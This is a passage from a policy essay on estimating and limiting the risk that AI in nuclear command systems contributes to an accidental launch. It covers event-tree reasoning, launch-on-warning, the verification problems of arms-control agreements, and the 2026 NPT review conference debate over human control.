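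| Another safeguard limits the worst harm | Yes, by replacing the part | Not after a launch |

An officer could fill in this table in an hour without inventing any probabilities. But counting the criteria gives each the same weight, as OWASP's formula does with its ten factors. A program that recommends nuclear targets well before a war could meet five of the six criteria and still contribute to a catastrophe. Lin's criteria are better for deciding which uses to examine first than for deciding how much risk to accept.

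Lin also argues that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command separately from the forces that AI helps to control. A state with missiles in fixed silos may feel that it has to *launch on warning*, which means launching them before an incoming attack can destroy them. Without those missiles, leaders could wait to see whether any warheads explode.

The event tree can include this effect. If having time to wait cut the leaders' chance of acting on a false warning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the risk in the version with credulous operators would fall from 5 in 10 million to 5 in a billion. The state would meet the limit without changing its AI, and this would count under a performance-based rule. But changes that give leaders more time are politically difficult. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning policies seem to be holding to them more firmly.

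Governments also fear missing a real attack. A state could meet any limit on accidental launches by making its weapons almost impossible to fire, but it would see this as giving up its deterrent. Su and colleagues warn that the fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt AI faster. A standard that governments would accept probably needs a second figure, for the chance that a real warning fails to get through.

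### What if nobody can calculate the risk?

Saltini and Pan anticipate that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They argue that trying to quantify it would be "worthwhile nevertheless", because it would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate.

This is partly convincing. A state that tried to complete the tree would learn which steps it couldn't estimate, and it could keep AI out of those steps or strengthen the safeguards before them. In the example, if leaders might act on as many as 1 in 10 false warnings, the automatic checks and operators together would have to let through no more than 1 false report in 100,000. A state that couldn't show that they did would have good reason to produce fewer false reports, perhaps by leaving the AI out.

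But a risk that nobody has calculated isn't necessarily high, and a rule requiring human approval may still help. An official could also assume that all the safeguards are independent, announce a risk of 1 in 100 million and stop looking for problems. That would create the same illusion of safety that Saltini and Pan see in promises of human control.

Comparing two versions of a system is easier than calculating the absolute risk of either. Suppose a new AI model triples the number of false reports but also helps the automatic checks miss only 1 in 500 of them instead of 1 in 100. The number of false reports that reach operators is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times what it was, a 40% fall. If the operators and leaders respond to these reports as they did before, the launch risk also falls by 40%, whatever their failure rates are. An assessor could therefore judge whether AI increases the risk, which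 is Saltini and Pan's broader goal, without knowing how a president would behave. The assessor would mainly need to test whether people trust the new model's reports more than the old model's.

### Could states check each other's numbers?

Lin thinks no one could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, and inspectors can't tell what a computer does without examining the code running on it, which a determined state could disguise. He concludes that governments shouldn't rely on mutual restraint and should limit their own risky uses of AI.

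Saltini and Pan also think that rules about AI would be exceedingly difficult to verify, and consider this a reason to agree on broad safety goals instead. But to check a claim of 1 in 10 million, a rival would need the whole event tree and the test results behind it. The rival could learn from these which safeguards were weakest and which failed together, so no state is likely to hand them over.

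States also disagree about what belongs in the calculation. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software and applications, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from monitoring threats to directing forces. The two governments could therefore report the same probability for very different systems.

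Su and colleagues are more hopeful than Lin about cooperation. They want nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and to support general principles with safety standards, reliability testing and oversight. They recommend starting with concrete goals that are easy to achieve soon. A verified limit of 1 in 10 million would not fit that description, but a promise to test warning crews every year with planted false reports would, and each state could keep its results secret.

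### Governments are still debating human control

Saltini and Pan wanted the United States and China to agree on numerical safety goals first and then involve other countries, partly through reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty's members held a review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Published accounts of the negotiations there describe an argument over human control but mention no numerical limit.

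The conference president's first draft, circulated on 6 May, called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several wanted it to refer explicitly to decisions on using the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that Russia objected to the reference as unnecessary and that it disappeared from the text.

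APLN interprets the deletion as a sign that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. This is doubtful for some of them, since *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised human control in 2022.

Keeping the sentence would not have produced an agreement. On 22 May the conference president announced that there was no consensus on the final draft, mainly because of a dispute over Iran (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

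On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright, called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine countries that have or are thought to have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Only those nine countries have the data needed to fill in an event tree.
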